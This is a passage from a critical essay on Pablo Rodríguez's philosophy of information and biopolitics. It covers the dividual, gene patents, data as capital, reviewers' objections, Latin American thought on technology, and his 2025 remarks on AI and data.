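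Two changes follow. First, medicine aims at *optimisation*. Doctors still cure the sick, but people increasingly expect to improve healthy bodies too. Rose remarks that molecular enhancement makes humans more biological, not less, because it works on the organism from within instead of attaching equipment to it. The remark is useful because readers might otherwise take "machine" in Rodríguez's argument to mean a cyborg.

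The other change is that medicine extends to diseases people do not yet have. To take an example from outside the book, harmful variants of the BRCA1 gene greatly raise a woman's risk of breast cancer. A carrier may feel well, but after a genetic test she has scans to attend and perhaps preventive surgery to consider. Rodríguez compares this attitude with the *praemeditatio malorum* of the ancient Stoics, who prepared for misfortune by imagining it in advance. In his view, calculating risks has replaced meditating on them. Ortiz Palacios concludes that because people can always find out more about themselves, they can never feel that they have taken enough care.

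That burden is real, but early surgery can save a carrier's life. A critic of risk prevention has to be able to say when prevention is good medicine. Rodríguez's concept is more useful for describing how responsibility for health moves to the individual than for distinguishing helpful tests from useless ones.

Molecular biopolitics also has an economic side, which Rodríguez calls *biocapital*. Firms use the fact that material is alive to make it productive, for example by growing a cell line or patenting a biological process. The material goes on living in a laboratory, outside the body it came from. Michou reports that the book, following the jurist Marcela Iacub, treats this as a split between body and life that bioethics has gradually had to accept. Foucault's biopolitics, by contrast, reached life only through whole bodies.

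### Part of a person, but not the person

Rodríguez told Lorca that the dividual, a person handled in parts, is hard to grasp because most people still assume that body, person, individual and subject are the same thing. He used two examples to distinguish them.

The first is the social media profile. Its owner edits some of it, and the platform compiles the rest from the behaviour of the owner and other people. The profile is part of the person but not identical to them. The platform helps to define the people it connects, so the profile is not a copy of its owner.

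His other example is genetic analysis, in which he distinguishes four levels: the information in the molecules, the sequence that expresses it, the tissue from which a laboratory takes the sequence, and the body the tissue belongs to. A result at any level provides information about a person, but none of the levels is the person. People are therefore scattered across "packages of data" that belong to them, but not in the way a hand does.

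Rodríguez added that a sequence does not exist outside a tissue. This is no longer quite right, since a laboratory can store a sequence as a computer file and rebuild the DNA from it. But the correction helps his argument, because a sequence stored this way is even easier to separate from the body.

The two examples differ more than he suggests. A platform constructs a profile and revises it daily, and the profile can be wrong about the person it describes. A gene sequence hardly changes during a lifetime, and relatives share much of it. Because people can close an account but cannot give up their genome, a rule that protects their profiles, such as a right to have them deleted, might do little for their genetic data.

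In *The Dividual*, Bruno and Rodríguez (2021) hold that the dividual is in tension with the modern individual but does not replace, divide or duplicate it, whereas Deleuze wrote as if dividuals were replacing individuals. They describe a "complex dividual-individual composition". This is more accurate, because a bank may assess a loan with data from thousands of people, but one named individual has to repay it. They also use Simondon's theory of individuation to propose that people become subjects partly through such data and biological material, a process they call *dividuation*.

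The direction of causation is less clear. Rodríguez suggests, in a passage of the book that Ortiz Palacios quotes, that the new forms of power and accumulation exist because ways of becoming a subject have changed. He argued the reverse to Lorca, saying that ways of becoming a subject change once people's relationships pass through data processing. Both can be true if each change reinforces the other, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the account.

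### Who can own a gene, and would a public Google help?

The case of DNA, which Rodríguez discussed with Osorio and Polo, shows most clearly why he puts criticism of knowledge before political criticism.

1. Suppose biologists hold that DNA controls the whole development of a living being.
2. Researchers will then concentrate on reading sequences, and firms on turning them into property. Whoever patents a sequence owns a small part of any treatment or tissue that depends on it.
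3. Suppose instead that the cell, its metabolism and its surroundings regulate DNA. A firm that wanted to own what matters would have to own "an entire ecosystem".
4. Ownership is then harder to justify, so a choice between theories in biology favours one view of property over another.
5. Anyone who leaves the biology unquestioned has therefore already given up much of the political argument.

He reasons in the same way about data, so he expects little from a state-run Google with the same conception of data. It would only exchange "chicha for lemonade", one drink for another. He argues that nothing in the technology requires data to be a raw material for profit, but that people who accept Google's conception have no alternative to offer. He supports campaigns for privacy but has similar doubts about them, because he thinks they defend an idea that is itself in crisis.

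The second step in the argument about DNA is weak, because a sequence only has to be useful to be worth owning. It does not have to control development. The American company Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and a related gene, and sold tests based on them. The tests needed only a reliable link between certain variants and cancer, which is compatible with any theory of how cells regulate genes. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company cannot patent a naturally occurring piece of DNA merely because it has isolated it, since such DNA is a product of nature. The court still allowed patents on certain synthetic DNA. The judges did not have to decide whether genes control development, so neither the patents nor the ruling against them depended much on the theory that Rodríguez wants to criticise.

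Rodríguez himself raises a further difficulty. He told Osorio and Polo that firms realised some time ago that DNA does not determine everything, and that they now patent processes, such as the activity of an enzyme. A more contextual biology has therefore given firms something else to own without making ownership harder. Rodríguez attributes this to the "elasticity" of the episteme, which follows that of the economy. That seems true, but it means that the economic interest can survive a change of theory, so critics who win the argument about DNA may change little.

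The argument about Google depends on the public company recording the same behaviour, making the same profiles and using them for the same ends. Such a company would resemble the private one, and might be more dangerous in the hands of a government. But public ownership could change the ends. In his 2025 article, Rodríguez adopts the view that nothing is data in itself and that data are never simply "given", because someone takes them from the world for a purpose. On this view, a search engine with no advertising to sell might have no reason to collect most of what Google collects. A new owner could change what counts as data, and politics would then come before the criticism of knowledge.

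Rodríguez's own history of the platforms also begins with politics. He told Osorio and Polo that governments made companies such as Google and Uber possible by deregulating telecommunications in the 1990s. He adds that theorists of the information society had anticipated this deregulation. His account therefore leaves some role for ideas, though governments could have deregulated for ordinary economic reasons.

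Rodríguez's politics therefore fits his concept of information but does not follow from it. He sometimes claims no more than this, as when he describes an "alliance" between certain theories and certain ideas of property. This weaker claim is plausible and useful. Michou cites Rose, who reports a similar suggestion by the anthropologist Sarah Franklin that describing nature as information made it possible to turn life into capital. A description can make a policy look natural, and criticising the description reopens debate about the policy. But legislators and courts can often act without a new theory of data or DNA.

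### Is data a new kind of capital?

Karl Marx used "primitive accumulation" for the seizure of land and colonial wealth that preceded industrial capitalism. The political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri extended the phrase to information, and Rodríguez adopted it in 2010. Ten years later, when Lorca asked him about new forms of accumulation, Rodríguez was more cautious. He raised the possibility that platforms, algorithms and data amount to a new primitive accumulation, but said he had no settled view.

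Rodríguez was hesitant about labour, because people produce valuable data all day without feeling that they are working and without exchanging their time for a wage. Either this is a kind of work that nineteenth-century categories don't cover, or some economic value no longer comes from work. He would not say whether to call the gain "surplus value", Marx's term for what workers produce beyond their wages. He also pointed out that factories still exist, so any new form of accumulation operates alongside the old one.

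Another reason for caution is that peasants driven off common land lost the use of it, whereas people who give away their location data can still use that information themselves. They lose control over how others use it. In the 2025 article, Rodríguez writes instead that platforms turn more and more of social life into *rent*, meaning income from controlling something that others need. Rent seems the better term, because we can use it to explain the profits without deciding whether clicking is work.

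### Resistance without a single subject

Rodríguez told Lorca that nobody really knows where resistance lies today. He doesn't expect the return of a political subject like the labour movement, with stable demands and a clear idea of whom to negotiate with. The Arab Spring raised hopes that digital networks would create a new kind of political bond, but he thinks events showed those hopes were excessive. Global power is so diffuse that people mostly fight over local questions. He sees more and more resistance, but it is episodic and very hard to unify, and he calls it "dividual" too.

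He does not regard it as a failure. People need less organisation than before to resist, and he doubts that a fragile organisation is necessarily a weak one. This is a fair warning against judging every protest by the standards of a trade union or a party. But some of the measures he discusses in 2025 need the kind of organisation whose decline he describes. Platform workers who form a union have to agree on demands and keep negotiating with the same company, and a state that wants to regulate platforms needs officials who keep working after the protest ends.

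## Reviews, objections and place in Latin American thought on technology

Ortiz Palacios, who reviewed the book for the Buenos Aires journal *Tecnología & Sociedad* in 2019, discussed the political chapters at some length. The two reviewers who followed in 2020 gave those chapters a few sentences and judged the book mainly as a history of the sciences.

Ortiz Palacios, then a doctoral student at the University of Buenos Aires, where Rodríguez teaches, calls the author "Manolo" throughout. He admires the writing and considers the book an essay rather than a "paper", although it borrows academic habits where it needs them. In his view, Rodríguez thinks with Foucault, Deleuze and Simondon instead of commenting on them, and offers no system or user's manual. He says the book needs readers with the time and patience to reread it, and he thinks such readers are now rare. He hopes they will stop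 treating other forms of existence, from cells to algorithms, as "our slaves or enemies".

He raises no objection, and in one place he goes further than Rodríguez does in interviews. He writes that genes, proteins and neurons are now the subjects as well as the objects of knowledge, and that they have taken over representing the world. Rodríguez usually claims only that scientists describe them this way. If a sympathetic reader comes away with the stronger claim, the book probably doesn't rule it out clearly enough.

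In a one-column review in *Prismas*, a journal of intellectual history, Heredia read the book as an intellectual, technical and political history of cybernetics. He notes that Rodríguez finds the best sign of the new arrangement in cybernetics rather than in French structuralism, the linguistic turn, geopolitics or a general change of world view. Geopolitics is the hardest of these to set aside, because Wiener's work on feedback grew out of wartime research on anti-aircraft guns and the American military paid for much of early computing.

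### Can one wake from the "cybernetic sleep"?

Ferrari, who reviewed the book for the Padua journal *Universa*, is the most demanding of the three. He thinks Rodríguez fully achieved his aim of analysing the present age as completely as possible, and calls the book an "obligatory stage" for anyone interested in its subjects. He then asks whether we can wake from the "cybernetic sleep", referring to an article by the German media historian Claus Pias. The phrase recalls the "anthropological sleep", Foucault's name for the modern habit of tracing every question back to man. Perhaps people today are equally unable to think without the concept of information. If so, Rodríguez's book may share that limitation, because it organises seventy years of science around information.

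Ferrari only sketches his objection, mostly by naming other works, but its steps can be reconstructed. Archaeology leaves aside whether the statements it describes are true. An archaeologist can show when biologists began to speak of a genetic programme, but not whether they were wrong to do so. Ferrari therefore wants an approach "more epistemological than archaeological", which would treat cybernetics as a product of its time and also judge it.

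Ferrari bases his judgment on the work of Georges Canguilhem, the historian of the life sciences who examined Foucault's doctoral thesis. Canguilhem called a theory a *scientific ideology* when it imitates an established science but extends it to matters where that science's standards of proof no longer apply. One of his examples was Herbert Spencer, who turned a law about the growth of embryos into a law of progress for the whole universe. Ferrari holds that cybernetics is ideological in its very posture. By analogy with Spencer, he may mean that feedback explains a thermostat very well, but that this success is no evidence that a society is the same kind of system.

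Ferrari then points to researchers who have broken with this vocabulary in fields that had used it for years. The physicist Francis Bailly and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo defend an idea of living beings that is incompatible with that of molecular biology. Longo argues, among other things, that a computer running the same programme twice on the same input gives the same result, whereas organisms constantly vary, and this variation helps them survive and evolve.

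The philosopher Catherine Malabou makes a similar break in the study of the brain by distinguishing plasticity from flexibility. A flexible thing yields to outside pressure, whereas a plastic thing can both take and give form, so a plastic brain partly makes itself. Ferrari uses this distinction against both the rigid programmes of early cognitive science and the flexibility of "a certain connectionism". This directly affects Rodríguez's argument, because he presents connectionism as the move away from a rigid picture of the brain. Malabou's readers could reply that a network that adjusts its connections until its errors fall is still adapting to a target someone else has set.

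Ferrari ends by saying that philosophers should find a way to think about the unity of the sciences without losing what is peculiar to each, and should define a concept of organisation free of the "determinism, more or less radical" of cybernetics and systems theory.

The charge of determinism is surprising, because Wiener opened his best-known popular book by crediting the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs with bringing chance into physics, and Shannon's theory is about uncertainty. The charge makes more sense if it means that somebody has to specify a system's goals and possible states in advance. A thermostat cannot change its goal of regulating temperature, and an engineer can calculate H only after listing the possible messages. Organisms seem able to change what counts as a goal or a possibility. In this sense the objection is serious, and it applies even to the parts of cybernetics that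 rely most on probability.

### A partial answer

Several of Rodríguez's comments to Osorio and Polo in 2021 bear on this objection, although neither of them raised it with him. He told them that the concept of an episteme is politically useful because it shows that the new sciences "are not self-evident", and that one need not accept their claims as true. He found it absurd to think of one molecule giving orders to another, like a general to soldiers. He also pointed out that biologists disagree about how far one can describe cells as communicating.

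So he is willing to judge. He corrected himself mid-sentence to say that the choice between seeing DNA as controlling development and seeing it as regulated by the cell is "epistemological", not "epistemic", which is almost the distinction Ferrari draws. He added that there are many definitions of information and that each leads to a different policy. In other words, the informational episteme contains rival views, and one can take sides among them without leaving it.

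This answers about half of the objection, because Rodríguez does not say how to choose between the rivals. He stresses that regulated DNA makes living things harder to own. A biologist would need experimental reasons to prefer it, and those exist, but they did not come from archaeology. In his 2019 article on biomolecules, Rodríguez replaced the model of sender and receiver with social discourse, but molecules that take part in a discourse are still communicating. By Ferrari's standard, he has hardly moved away from the idea of communication. A concept of organisation that started from metabolism or development might do better. Rodríguez mentions the material for such a concept, but neither he nor Ferrari builds one.

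### How other writers use the book

Later writers have mostly applied the book's concepts. Examples include work by an Argentine social scientist, a Chilean literary critic and a philosopher in Colombia, none of whom set out to test whether the sciences share an episteme.

Michou, who teaches in the Argentine province of Entre Ríos, asks what has become of Foucault's categories of life, labour and language since the 1970s. He relies on Rodríguez for language and partly for life. For labour he turns to other authors, including Nick Srnicek on digital platforms and Shoshana Zuboff on "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit from predicting behaviour. He concludes that Rodríguez's *homo communicans* is the new human figure. He does not discuss how this differs from Rodríguez's own scheme, in which the machine replaces "man".

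Rodríguez's chapter on labour contains a possible test of the idea that life, labour and language were rearranged together, but he doesn't pursue it. Following the critic Mark Fisher and the economist Christian Marazzi, he dates the end of Fordism, the system of mass production and stable factory jobs, to 6 October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve acted to raise interest rates. If that date is right, labour changed some thirty years after biologists and engineers adopted the language of information, for reasons that had a lot to do with inflation, foreign competition and the power of trade unions. Anyone who thinks the three changed together has to explain the delay.

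The Chilean example, Jiménez Barrera's *¿Cripto-cuerpo?* (2023), starts from *Las constelaciones oscuras* (2015), a novel by the Argentine writer Pola Oloixarac. Its characters work on a project to record the DNA of Latin America's millions of inhabitants. Artificial noses hidden in cities pick DNA fragments out of the air, sequence them and send the results to a database. Jiménez Barrera uses the story to define the "crypto-body", the organic body at the moment it enters a digital system and becomes a cipher that usually only those in power can read. The word also suggests a crypt, because the ordinary body is left suspended.

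He takes from Rodríguez the notions of the dividual and of code, which reduces a thing to its essentials so that it can be recovered later. Both suit the novel. In one scene the engineers have gathered all their data but can't make sense of them, because they have no criterion for turning them into information. The scene illustrates well Rodríguez's view that data are never simply given.

But the novel also creates a difficulty for the concept of the dividual, which was supposed to describe a power that no longer depends on the individual. The noses exist to identify people, and a scrap of DNA leads back to one person. Jiménez Barrera says that the project achieves an "exact" transfer of the subject, but he does not comment on this difficulty. In any case, a novel can only illustrate a theory of power, not confirm it.

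The longest summary of the book's political half is in a chapter published in Ecuador by a philosopher who teaches in Bogotá. Roberto Alba, in *¿Qué humano en tiempos de biopolítica y gubernamentalidad?*, asks what kind of human being present-day power produces. He reports in detail an idea that the reviewers barely mention, the "bio-selfie", Rodríguez's word for the ways in which people fashion and display themselves through biology. There are three:

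- Cosmetic surgery depends on immunology, because the body has to tolerate silicone, botox or gold thread.
- Brain scans and psychiatric drugs encourage people to think of their moods as chemistry, for example to see depression as a matter of serotonin levels.
- Genetics encourages people to store eggs, sperm or stem cells against future risks, which separates life from the ageing of the body.

Rodríguez's serotonin example is stronger now, because researchers have since cast serious doubt on that simple explanation of depression. The explanation's popularity therefore owed more to how people wanted to understand themselves than to the evidence.

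Roberto Alba departs from a strict reading of Deleuze by denying that there is any important break between discipline and control. He thinks the two need each other, an argument he borrows from the Italian philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato. Lazzarato argues that capitalism gives each person an identity with duties attached, such as worker or debtor, and also uses people as components of larger machines, such as the financial system; a credit card does both. Rodríguez came to a similar view when he described individuals and dividuals as existing together. Roberto Alba ends by asking, without answering, whether something constant might run through all the historical versions of the human. A positive answer would be awkward for both Foucault and Rodríguez.

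### An Argentine discussion of technology

Much of the discussion that led to the book took place through translation. Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that when he began working on Simondon, the philosopher was not well known in Argentina, unlike Foucault. In 2007 he and Margarita Martínez published a Spanish translation of Simondon's main book on technology. Pirrotta and colleagues also list a 2015 volume he co-edited on culture and technique in Simondon, *Amar a las máquinas* ("Loving Machines"). Ferrari counts him among Simondon's major interpreters in Spanish. Cactus was a natural publisher for him because it also publishes Simondon's lecture courses and Deleuze's lectures on Foucault.

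Martínez approaches technology from the user's side. According to Jiménez Barrera, Martínez describes the smartphone as a "subjective prosthesis" and argues that machines create "third states" between opposites that modern people took for granted. Her examples are the vegetative state, between life and death, and hormone therapy, which unsettles the division between man and woman. Rodríguez finds the same blurring between human and machine, but looks for it in scientists' concepts.

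Flavia Costa is closer to Rodríguez's political concerns. In *Tecnoceno* (2021) she distinguishes five processes, which can be illustrated with a heartbeat. A watch records it (datafication) and converts the record into binary code (digitalisation). A common standard lets other devices read the data (protocolisation), an insurer can follow the wearer's health (surveillance), and somebody sells the data (commodification). Rodríguez insists that data do not have to be a source of profit, but his politics also needs a way to ask where a law should intervene, which Costa's five steps provide. A government might, for instance, allow the first three and forbid the sale.

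Costa also disagrees with the Korean-German philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who thinks power over bodies has given way to power over minds. She thinks digital technology still governs living bodies. Rodríguez's molecular biopolitics implies that he agrees with her.

Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that the world was in a hard technological and political war, which the pandemic had intensified, and that Latin Americans needed to decide for themselves how to respond. He considered it essential to talk about *technological sovereignty*, by which he means the ability to ask why technologies developed in one way and not another. This is a more basic sense than the common one, a country's control over its own networks, software and data. He said he and others in Chile, Argentina and Brazil were trying to study the political role of mathematics, a phrase that would have sounded "completely ridiculous"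 forty years earlier.

This is more a programme than a position. The book's history takes place largely in Europe and the United States, and its main philosophers are French, but Latin America has a famous case of its own. From 1971 to 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile worked with the British cybernetician Stafford Beer on Cybersyn, a system that linked state-run factories with Santiago by telex. When lorry owners went on strike in 1972, officials used the telex network to keep supplies moving. Beer's ideas about feedback came from the same tradition as those of his capitalist clients, but the government used them for different ends. The case supports Rodríguez's view that information systems need not serve private profit, but it is less favourable to his view that the concept of information must change first.

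There is modest evidence that the book circulated abroad. A Portuguese version of Lorca's interview appeared in Brazil the day after the original, and Herder lists the book on its Mexican site. These, along with the review from Padua and the work from Chile and Colombia, suggest a scattered academic readership, mainly in Latin America.

### What he said about AI in 2025

In December 2025 Pirrotta and colleagues published an interview with Rodríguez, who answered in WhatsApp voice messages and in one of them described WhatsApp as largely a spying program. He said people underestimate the effects of three accelerations: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the pandemic of 2020 and the spread of AI around 2023. After the attacks, states and companies came to treat mass data collection as normal. The pandemic made the use of corporate platforms normal too, so that teachers now open Google Meet without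 asking whether there is an alternative. AI increases the demand for data again.

He objects to talk of AI's "impact" because the word suggests something arriving from outside. In his account, people already followed patterns in what they watched, bought and believed, and AI calculates those patterns faster. Systems formalise the patterns, compare them and return them as suggestions. He also calls AI a transfer of intelligence to machines, and he worries that people who answer prompts all day without thinking lose some of their own intelligence.

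The description fits recommendation systems, which are his main example. It fits less well for systems that write software or carry out long tasks, because their users often want something they could not have done themselves. Rodríguez partly allows for this when he says that constant contact with calculated patterns produces new habits as well as copies of old ones.

His interviewers also asked about the growth of abuse against women and trans people. Rodríguez answered that filter bubbles, in which platforms mostly show people what they already agree with, confirm and amplify the hatred behind it but did not start it. After the Berlin Wall fell, he argued, capitalism had no counterweight, progressive governments in Latin America were left to manage a poverty they had not caused, and people directed their resentment at the wrong targets.

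That is a reasonable warning against blaming software for everything, but a platform can also expose people to opinions they never held, and he gives an example himself. When his daughter was about thirteen and preparing for the entrance exam to a traditional secondary school, Instagram showed her videos saying that school was useless and that she should invest her money and exercise a lot. Nothing in the story suggests that she already agreed.

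His remedies are traditional. He wants social scientists to help design technology, because these systems calculate society, and he wants citizens to learn to program. He thinks public universities should keep criticism alive, but he regards critics who refuse to have anything to do with AI as conservatives in disguise. He thinks children's rights need to be restored more than rethought. In 2021 he had doubts about privacy campaigns, but he now connects privacy with safety, integrity and identity, and wants young people to learn that privacy violations harm them as citizens.

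He justified this return to modern ideas by saying that "no different society has formed" and that laws, institutions and the people attached to them still exist. This position is politically sensible but hard to reconcile with the radical break he announced in the closing pages of *Las palabras en las cosas*.
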